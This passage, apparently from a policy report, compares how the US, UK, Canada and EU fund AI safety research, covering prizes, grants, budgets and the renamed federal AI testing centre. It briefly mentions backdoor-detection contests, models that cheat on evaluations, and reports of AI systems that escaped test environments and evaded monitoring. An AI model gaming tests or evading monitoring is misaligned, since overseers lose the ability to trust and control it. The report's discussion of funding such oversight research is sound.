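DARPA said all seven finalists would release their systems as open-source software, and four released theirs when DARPA announced the results. Zhang and colleagues used a fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system in their own tests, so at least that part is useful outside the contest.

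Releasing software does not mean that anyone will run it, so DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for deployment. Teams would get the money only if they showed that they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. The $1.4 million was about 6% of all the prize money from the semifinal onwards.

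### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme paid for research on AI safety. NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024, on about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Two linked private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the $20 million programme. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million. If that was the whole private share, private donors paid one dollar for every three federal dollars, while the 2028 target for prizes is three private dollars for every federal dollar. NSF barred universities from promising their own money.

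The donors had little formal control over the awards. NSF made the decisions, and the donors' employees could not take part in any proposal. The donors could watch the review and read the experts' comments with the names removed.

#### What NSF asked for

Each proposal had to explain in plain English what safety meant for its system and under what conditions the system would be safe. It also needed a method for measuring how safe the system was and a plan for testing that method. Researchers on the larger projects had to run experiments on a real learning system. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.

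NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. This made it harder for researchers to relabel general AI research as safety research, which a prize that depends only on a score does nothing to prevent.

NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, such as work on jailbreaks. Defending against attackers is one of AI Forge's three subjects.

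#### Awards and results

In the first round, NSF gave 11 projects $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. Many of the projects concerned robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Princeton researchers, for example, set out to monitor robots and intervene when they act unsafely, and a University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations. ChatGPT appears in only one of NSF's project summaries, for a Harvard project on mathematical guarantees for generative AI. Most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal verification or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, according to *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the programme's 2025 workshop.

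The second round included more work on general-purpose models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported an $800,000 award to two professors at the University of Illinois to monitor, improve and certify such models.

NSF has since archived the programme, with no reason or successor given on its page. The call covered only the two years, so NSF may have let the programme end on schedule. But one award runs until September 2027, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems.

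The programme's achievements are much harder to assess than the number of patched flaws. NSF said the programme would succeed if developers of future systems could explain why their systems were safe and support that explanation with rigorous evidence. That could take many years and would be hard to trace to 11 projects from 2023. The programme did bring together researchers who had worked separately. At the workshop, they and their guests suggested competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems, so some of the people who benefited most from grants also saw a use for contests.

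#### The risk to grant holders

Grants pay researchers even if their work fails, but the government can still end them for other reasons. By 21 May 2025, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Education research lost the most.

The administration also suspended computer science grants. Shan (2025), in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, counted 280 suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, that summer, 65 of them from NSF's computer science directorate. UCLA had a share in one of the 11 safety projects, but Shan's totals do not show whether the suspensions included it. At Berkeley, which had a share in two others, the government suspended 18 grants in April 2026. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks such cuts, found that a court had already restored two of them once.

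A team preparing for a prize contest faces this risk because the agency could cancel the contest after the team has spent its own savings. A winner no longer faces it after collecting the money.

### Which problems suit which instrument

In economic theory, the choice between prizes, grants and managed programmes depends largely on what the agency knows. If it can describe the result it wants but does not know who can produce it or how, a prize lets anyone try. If it can recognise good researchers but cannot yet describe the result, a grant makes more sense. A managed programme suits an agency that knows enough to direct the work and needs several teams' results to fit together.

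Finding backdoors in AI models would suit a prize. The organisers could train models with hidden behaviours that only certain phrases trigger, give them to the teams and count how many triggers each team finds. Checking an answer would take seconds, and the organisers could make new models for every round. But teams might learn to find only the kind of backdoor that organisers plant. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash proved that a flaw was real even if nobody had planted it, but there may be no similar proof that an ordinary model has a hidden aim.

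Grants suit research questions for which nobody can yet write a fair pass mark, such as why large models fail in situations unlike their training, or what safety should mean for a medical assistant. Some of these questions may also need more time than a single award allows. The New Lines Institute proposed an NSF institute for one approach to safety-critical AI, funded at $80 million to $100 million over five years. That would be $16 million to $20 million a year, up to twice the annual budget of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

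A managed programme would be best for a problem such as stopping a group of military AI agents when an enemy controls some of them. A public contest would work badly because the teams would need classified information, secure computers and regular contact with the people who will use the system. The teams would also need coordination, since one might build the monitoring and another the shutdown procedure, and a programme manager could make sure the two worked together.

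Supporters of prizes have good replies to some of these points. Kratsios and Vought argue that well-designed prizes attract unusual entrants, bring different fields together and raise private capital for a small public outlay. They also think review panels tend to favour small advances over unconventional ideas. Supporters could add that safety is just as hard to measure in a grant, but the difficulty is less visible because no one runs a test at the end. The AI Cyber Challenge shows that organisers can pay teams before the final and fix a flawed rule between rounds.

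This reply is convincing where organisers can check the answer. It is weaker for problems with no market, where larger prizes or early payments may bring in enough teams but also make the three-to-one target harder to reach. Kratsios and Vought cite no studies for their claims about prizes. They acknowledge in the same memorandum that the government spends comparatively little on studying which ways of funding research work best.

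The two cases can't settle the matter either, because DARPA and NSF were paying for different things. An agency could learn more by funding work on the same problem in both ways. For backdoors, it could first give several universities grants to develop realistic test models. It could then offer a prize for finding the backdoors hidden in them, and invite grant holders who had not built the models to compete against everyone else.

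## How much is spent, and the federal centre that tests AI models

Official figures on federal AI research do not include a separate total for AI safety. The White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research as a whole in fiscal year 2026. A few programmes that are clearly about safety have known budgets. One is the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, which received about $11 million in 2026.

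### How officials count AI research

The $2.8 billion figure comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress on computing research. Agencies sort this research into 12 categories, including AI, cybersecurity, robotics and supercomputing, and count each dollar in only one. The requests for all 12 categories total $7.8 billion.

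AI does not fit neatly into one category, because people who study robots or medical data often work on it too. NITRD, the programme behind the report, therefore uses two counts:

- "Core AI" is research that is mainly about AI. Agencies requested $1,834 million for it in fiscal year 2026.
- The "AI crosscut" is the share of the other categories that also involves AI. It makes up the remaining $970 million or so.

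Agencies report their own crosscut figures. Suppose NSF gives $800,000 to a project that monitors robots for unsafe behaviour. If NSF lists the grant under robotics and judges half of the work to be AI research, $400,000 counts towards the $2.8 billion and none towards the $1,834 million.

Some agencies' totals depend heavily on which count is used. The Department of Homeland Security requested $8.7 million for core AI and another $34.9 million in the crosscut, mostly for cybersecurity. Including the crosscut makes its total five times as large.

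NSF's budget documents, which count AI spending in yet another way, show a request of $655 million for AI in 2026, 3% more than the $636 million planned for 2024. Funding in the core AI category, however, falls by 25% over the same period, from $550 million to $412 million. Whether NSF's AI funding is growing or shrinking therefore depends on which figure is used.

All the 2026 figures are requests. The National Science and Technology Council published them in May 2026, a year after the President sent that budget to Congress, and warned that they might not match final spending. Requested core AI funding is 22% below the estimated $2,357 million for 2025. Part of the fall is due to an extra $100 million that the Defense Department received in 2025. Without that and a smaller supplement for the Food and Drug Administration, the fall is about 19%. NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH)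 account for most of it.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All federal research and development | $181.4 billion | Fiscal year 2026 request |
| All computing and networking research | $7.8 billion | Fiscal year 2026 request |
| AI research, including the crosscut | $2.8 billion | Fiscal year 2026 request |
| Core AI research only | $1,834 million | Fiscal year 2026 request |
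| Core AI research at NIST | $47.8 million | Fiscal year 2026 request |
| The centre that tests AI models | $11.0 million | Budget level as of June 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service estimated the figure for all research, relying on OMB to identify what counts as research. By that estimate, AI made up about 1.5% of the research request.

### Why safety has no budget line

The council's report lists interpretability, controllability and steerability under "Security and resilience of AI systems", one of six focus areas within the AI category. The same area includes defending against cyberattacks that use AI and preventing data leaks. The report's tables divide the money by agency and category but not by focus area, so it is impossible to work out how much of the $1,834 million would go to interpretability.

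Some safety research is also outside the AI category. The robotics category ($278.7 million) includes the physical safety of robots that work near people. The category for computer-controlled physical systems such as power grids and medical devices ($91.5 million) has a focus area on safety and security. Counting only the AI category would miss this work, though adding both of these categories in full would include a great deal of ordinary engineering.

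The total also depends on what counts as safety. A $1 million grant to stop jailbreaks would count under the definition DARPA uses for AI Forge, but not under the one NSF used for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

The alternative is to add up programmes that are clearly about safety. NSF's programme had about $10 million a year, but only for 2023 and 2024. The testing centre received about $11 million in 2026. DARPA has not published a total for AI Forge, but if it chose one project for each of its 15 challenges and paid each the first-round maximum of $1.5 million, it would spend $22.5 million, excluding computing. Together, AI Forge and the centre would cost about $33.5 million, or about 1.2% of the $2.8 billion requested for AI research. This illustrative figure leaves out individual grants, secret defence work and research at the national laboratories, and it includes some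 work by the centre that is not about safety.

Congress could ask agencies for a better figure. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 already requires them to report their AI research consistently, and a similar rule could cover safety. Agencies would first have to agree on a definition. They might start to label ordinary reliability work as safety research if that helped them win funding. The rule could guard against this by adopting NSF's exclusion of projects that only improve ordinary performance.

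### The Genesis Mission's $5 billion

The largest recent sum for AI is for its use in science. On 22 July 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, whose challenge list has no entry on AI safety. More than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy also chose 278 projects that day.

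The White House did not say how much of the $5 billion was new money, but most of it probably isn't. Kratsios told the House science committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also told the committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. An agency whose budget is shrinking can pay for Genesis only by spending less on something else or by counting work it already does.

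Some of the commitments may not be cash. MeriTalk also listed computing resources among the contributions, and an agency can put a value on a supercomputer or health database it already owns. The announcement did not give the number of years the $5 billion covers. Since the sum is larger than the government's entire AI research request for 2026, it probably covers several years or includes things NITRD would not count as AI research.

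The $5 billion for AI for science is about 450 times the testing centre's $11 million, but this ratio does not accurately measure the gap between government spending on AI for science and on AI safety. Only the centre's figure is a yearly budget, and neither figure includes all the research of its kind. Still, the difference is too large for accounting to explain all of it.

### The budget request for fiscal year 2027

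The President's budget request for 2027 would make an overall cut of 10% to the non-defence programmes that Congress funds each year. It lists AI, quantum technology and critical minerals as priorities, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. NIH would receive $41 billion, a cut of 13%.

NSF's budget would fall by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University. The cut matters for safety research because NSF had the largest core AI request of any agency in 2026, 22% of the total, and many of its grants go to universities. Protecting AI funding from so large a cut would be difficult, since NSF would have to close or shrink many other programmes.

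NIST's budget request would increase funding for one subject while cutting the agency's overall funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out the figures on 16 June 2026.

| NIST funding, $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for small manufacturers | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0.0 | 175.0 |
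| Total, without local projects chosen by Congress | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

The testing centre's budget would rise from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would lose $114.7 million. If all the centre's money comes from the laboratory account, NIST's other laboratory work would lose about $132 million.

Gates and Szakal gave two purposes for the increase. The first is to speed up American AI and its adoption abroad. The second is to test commercial AI systems for risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and to examine leading Chinese models. So only part of the extra $17 million would pay for safety work.

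The House version restores the programme for small manufacturers but gives the laboratories $3.8 million less than the President requested. Gates and Szakal do not list the centre's share separately in their figures for the House version. As of June, the Senate had not written its version.

Congress raised NIST's total budget by 60% in 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but gave its laboratories 1.6% less than in 2025. The increase came mostly from $663 million for local projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them construction.

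Agencies also do not always spend what Congress gives them. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about gaps between planned and actual spending for 2026. Kovac reported that he said he was not aware of the details.

OSTP has a smaller budget than the testing centre. Its request for 2027 was $7.965 million and 33 staff positions, with funding unchanged from the previous two years (House Science Committee, 2026). With so few staff, OSTP depends on the agencies to tell it what they spend on any subject.

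### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It has changed its name twice, and only the 2025 change had much to do with its mission.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that year. The department complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The institute had relied on voluntary agreements with companies, so it is unclear which limits the department meant.

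The change shifted the centre's priorities to "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to compare American models with foreign ones, look for hidden behaviour in rivals' systems, and oppose foreign rules that the government considered too burdensome. The new mission left little room for longer-term questions, such as how to control much more capable future systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the institute under Biden, continued to work with CAISI.

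The centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump argued in the order that the older term no longer reflected what the technology could do, and told reporters it was "a fake word".

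Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that is better than people at every kind of mental work. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that today's models are not at that level, so the new term could cause confusion. CAISSI tests the same commercial models as before. It describes its main task as supporting testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial systems, which closely matches NIST's wording for CAISI in June.

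### What the centre tests and what it cannot require

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It also lists searching for backdoors in foreign models among its tasks. The centre leads unclassified evaluations and works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

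In 2026 the centre assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the centre did not need the developers' permission to test them. NIST also announced agreements with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Under the second agreement, the centre supports the testing of AI models that the government is considering buying.

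The centre also studies how to test models. One of its research articles is about models that cheat on evaluations, which can make a perfect test result meaningless. Agents are especially hard to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that older methods would check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. An agent might book it correctly after making a serious mistake, and testers would notice only if they examined every step.

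CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It does not regulate the companies and has no power of its own to delay a release. A company that dislikes the arrangement can offer less access or stop cooperating. Developers may share more with an agency that cannot punish them, but voluntary testing works worst when a company has something to hide.

The new safety pact between the White House and leading AI companies could make CAISI's role less clear. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). An independent committee will oversee those teams and is to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies ran their own evaluations and hired their own evaluators.

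One possible answer is access to classified information. For example, only a government tester can readily check a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons against classified information. However, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it would depend on the security agencies for that kind of test. Its clearer advantage over a hired auditor is that the company it tests does not pay it.

### Lost leaders and missing reports

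The centre had no stable leadership in 2026. In April, the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. His replacement left after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director. Other staff had left too, and the Associated Press called the centre "tiny" without giving a headcount.

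Recruiting for such an organisation is hard. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* advertised federal jobs, guest researcher places and partnerships with nonprofit groups, but AI companies want many of the same people. Specialists may also hesitate to join after seeing a director lose his job within days.

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out an executive order on AI. Trump had signed the order the week before. The White House had also told the centre to take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

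Officials disagreed about the reasons for the halt. Some complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross for protecting the public while promoting innovation. Security is also a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because attackers could use a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks.

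The centre still published some work, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The centre's page links to its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released only on 16 June. After the change of name, NIST also announced guidance from CAISSI on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The most important loss is of reports on how safely particular systems behave, which members of Congress began asking about in August.

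Without those reports, outside researchers cannot check the centre's methods, compare its findings with a developer's own claims, or learn from its mistakes. Because the centre's purpose includes better measurement, the lack of reports harms research as well as public oversight.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the White House had become more directly involved, and that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

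An earlier account is broadly similar but differs in the details. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

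The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, and the statement it issued neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement. The statement said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which coordinates federal policy on AI.

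Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to help the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also objected to treating model safety mainly as a national security issue. He thought this would increase secrecy and draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Supporters of the change plausibly argue that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has about $10 million a year, by the Associated Press's count, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An unfavourable test result might also have more effect if it went straight to the President's advisers.

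The centre was never legally independent, because NIST belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the President. But its technical staff worked in a measurement agency and could finish an assessment before anyone in the White House had a reason to care about the result, which protected the findings. If The Information is right, the centre's senior staff will now report to two officials who also shape AI policy, and one of them helped to stop the centre's public reports. That would make it easier to interfere with findings and harder to detect the interference, especially while the assessments remain private, though it does not prove that anyone has changed a finding.

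### What Congress could put into law

No law sets out what the centre must do, which is partly why the administration could change its name and mission so easily. Members of both parties want it to have more support. On 13 October 2026, Cantwell and Rounds, who had sponsored different grand challenge bills in 2024, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios about AI systems that had escaped from test environments and evaded monitoring. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter, in which they asked the administration to give CAISSI the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the centre and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers supplementing their work.

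The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, would require NIST to set up a Center for AI Standards and Innovation if Congress provided the money. A letter cannot create a duty or provide money, and the bill would do only the first. Lieu and Obernolte introduced the bill on 27 April 2026, and it went to seven House committees. The bill would put the centre's 2025 name into law, and Trump's order on terminology applies only as far as the law allows.

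The bill would require the centre to support research that assesses and reduces the risks of AI systems "across several timescales", including risks that people can already demonstrate. That wording could cover both weaknesses in today's models and problems that may appear only in later ones. The centre "may" also test models, but the bill would not require it to.

Other parts of the bill would affect its money and independence:

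- NIST would send Congress a yearly report with the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. This would give at least one part of federal safety work a regular public accounting, if Congress released the reports.
- Staff would have to follow NIST's scientific integrity policies. Employees, outside researchers and members of the public could report violations anonymously.
- A group of companies, universities, laboratories and civil society organisations would advise on gaps in the centre's research. NIST already has a consortium of this kind, which NIST has directed towards AI innovation and adoption.
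- The head of NIST, or someone that person chose, would direct the centre. The temporary arrangement of November 2026 could therefore become permanent.

The bill would also keep the centre weak as a regulator. It gives the centre no new power to enforce rules or demand data from companies, and it bars government agencies from using information that companies share with the centre to regulate them. Its sponsors may have thought this was necessary to get companies to cooperate. The whole section would expire six years after enactment.

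The bill authorises $10 million for 2027, slightly less than the centre already had and $18 million less than the President requested. Congress could still appropriate more, but members who opposed an increase could cite the lower authorisation.

H.R. 8516's integrity rules might help an employee who saw an official alter a test result. They would not stop the White House from asking staff to report to it, because the bill does not mention such arrangements. The bill also does not require the centre to publish its assessments of models, so officials could order another halt without breaking the law.

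## How other governments fund AI safety research

The United Kingdom and Canada have public funds only for AI safety research, so their spending is easier to identify than that of the United States. The European Union funds safety together with other AI research, but its AI Act also requires companies to test their systems. The sums below are in each government's own currency.

### The British Alignment Project

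The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models as the American centre does. It also pays researchers outside government. Its flagship fund, the Alignment Project, supports research on building AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control.

The institute launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

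#### Choosing topics and projects

The AI Security Institute chose the topics itself, starting from two questions: how people can prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if the systems attempt them, and how developers can design systems that do not attempt them. The institute's *Our priority research areas* broke these down into smaller questions for particular disciplines, running roughly from theory to experiments. Researchers could also propose other topics, and the institute suggested looking at lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas.

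The American grand challenge bills and White House memorandums mostly name only broad topics such as "safety" or "interpretability". The British list is closer to DARPA's 15 challenges for AI Forge, because it describes problems specific enough for a mathematician or an economist to work on.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the selection process:

1. Applicants sent in a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025. Staff judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team and budget could deliver the work.
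2. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its full proposal with a research sponsor from the institute.
3. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the proposals. Each organisation that had put money into the fund could also score them by its own criteria.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

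#### Partners and awards

The fund had grown to £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the UK government announced the awards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that OpenAI had added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The awards average about £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Some of the funding may not be cash, because the government also invited partners to contribute computing.

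OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to a fund run by the institute that tests their models, and they may score the proposals. NSF did not let the private donors to its own safety programme do this. A company could give low scores to research likely to expose weaknesses in its products, but it may also know better than any official which problems its engineers cannot solve.

Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

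- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible.
- Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour. One of their subjects is memory, since a developer can make a system forget things that a person would remember.
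- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. Developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions today's methods will settle on.

Two of these three are at American universities, so British money already pays for some safety research in the United States.

The institute pays its researchers monthly, after they do the work and report on agreed milestones. At the end, each team submits an evaluation report, and staff check whether the team did what it promised. That is stricter than NSF's practice of posting a public summary exactly as the researchers wrote it, though the institute does not say it will repeat any of the research.

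#### The missing second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a second round of grants that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later announced that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Its earlier schemes were smaller. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund with awards of £50,000 to £200,000, and 20 projects on the risks that AI poses to systems such as financial markets and energy grids.

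A shortage of money may not be the explanation. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, as part of a package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum after the Budget speech. The Treasury mentioned testing, research and technical standards but did not say how many years the money covers or how much will go to outside researchers.

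The same package has a £15 million AI prize, but the first award is for solving health problems. Safety researchers may benefit more from an extra £60 million for a scheme through which the government buys new technology. The scheme covers AI security, assurance and safe adoption as well as health and social care, so a firm that builds a good monitoring tool could sell it to the government.

### ARIA's change of plan

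Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research, much as DARPA does. It lets its programme directors choose their subjects and change course. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer, and runs until the end of 2027.

Dalrymple wanted a "gatekeeper" to check an AI system's plans before they were carried out. In an electricity grid, for example, an AI system would propose how to balance supply and demand, and would have to attach a mathematical proof that its plan stayed within set safety limits. The gatekeeper would check the proof against a model of the grid. Dalrymple hoped that if this worked in several industries, governments and companies might agree to release powerful AI only with such checks in place.

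The plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and trials in real industries. ARIA had set aside £18 million of the machine learning money for a single nonprofit and offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected every bid. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

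Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools instead. She also wrote that one reason for the wider change was that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA dropped its planned second call for trials in physical systems, such as energy and transport, and turned to cybersecurity.

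#### Proofs and attackers

The new work uses AI to write software and prove that it is secure. A team first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. AI agents write the code and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A small, separate program then checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, cites a test in which language models worked from 12,504 specifications and produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another.

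The call offered £20 million, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each development team. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, then an independent team with full access to their work spends a week trying to break the result. In the last week, the developers study the attack report and agree on a harder target with ARIA.

ARIA's test, in which attackers look for what the specification left out, is stricter than anything in the Alignment Project. The test works because a break-in is easy to recognise, which is also why DARPA could score its AI Cyber Challenge. A team studying whether a model has hidden aims would have no equivalent proof to offer.

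By October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA accepts further proposals from development teams on a rolling basis. Secure containment is a direct form of control, because an agent cannot leave a sandbox that has no flaws to exploit. Protecting phone software is valuable, but it counts as safety research only because AI has made ordinary software easier to attack. ARIA has kept the programme's name and its £59 million, but the amount that goes to research on controlling AI systems has probably fallen.

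### Canada's small grants

The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares its initials with the former American CAISI but is a separate body. The federal government announced $50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and set up the institute later that year under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. According to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, two organisations divide the research:

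- The National Research Council, a government research body, works on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity and national security.
- CIFAR, a charity in Toronto, received $27 million to fund projects that researchers propose.

Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the directors of the CIFAR programme would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. CIFAR's description of the programme also includes long-term risks from the most advanced systems.

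The Canadian program's first awards, for 2025, totaled $2.4 million for 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten projects received $100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other $1.4 million went to two larger projects, described in Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One aims to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects, and the other to protect courts from AI-generated evidence. More than half of the first year's money therefore went to problems that people already meet in daily life. Neither of the larger projects is about keeping a more capable system under control.

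In February 2026, CIFAR committed $1 million to four Canadian projects in the British-led Alignment Project, with up to $165,000 a year for each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). By joining, CIFAR could support alignment research without writing its own list of questions or organising its own review.

The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, the official record of the $27 million, lists the results officials expect, including information for policymakers, trained specialists, and the transfer of knowledge between universities and companies. CIFAR can meet these aims even if no AI system becomes measurably safer. They are reasonable for a country that wants to build up a research community, but they do not help anyone compare safety methods.

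### The European Union as funder and regulator

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has €14 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a work programme describing the subjects it wants studied, and researchers compete for grants. One call offers €90 million for "trustworthy" uses of AI in science.

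A larger call opened in January 2026. ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) put it at €221.8 million, for trustworthy AI services, data technology and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. The money also has to cover robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, and the Commission has reserved more than €40 million of it for open internet software. The full amount therefore can't be counted as AI safety funding. American officials face the same difficulty with their own total for AI research.

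Some Horizon Europe grants are lump sums. The Commission agrees on a price for each package of work and pays it when the researchers complete the package, even if the findings are disappointing. This suits research with uncertain results, but the payment shows only that the team completed the work.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a second source of support for safety research. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods.

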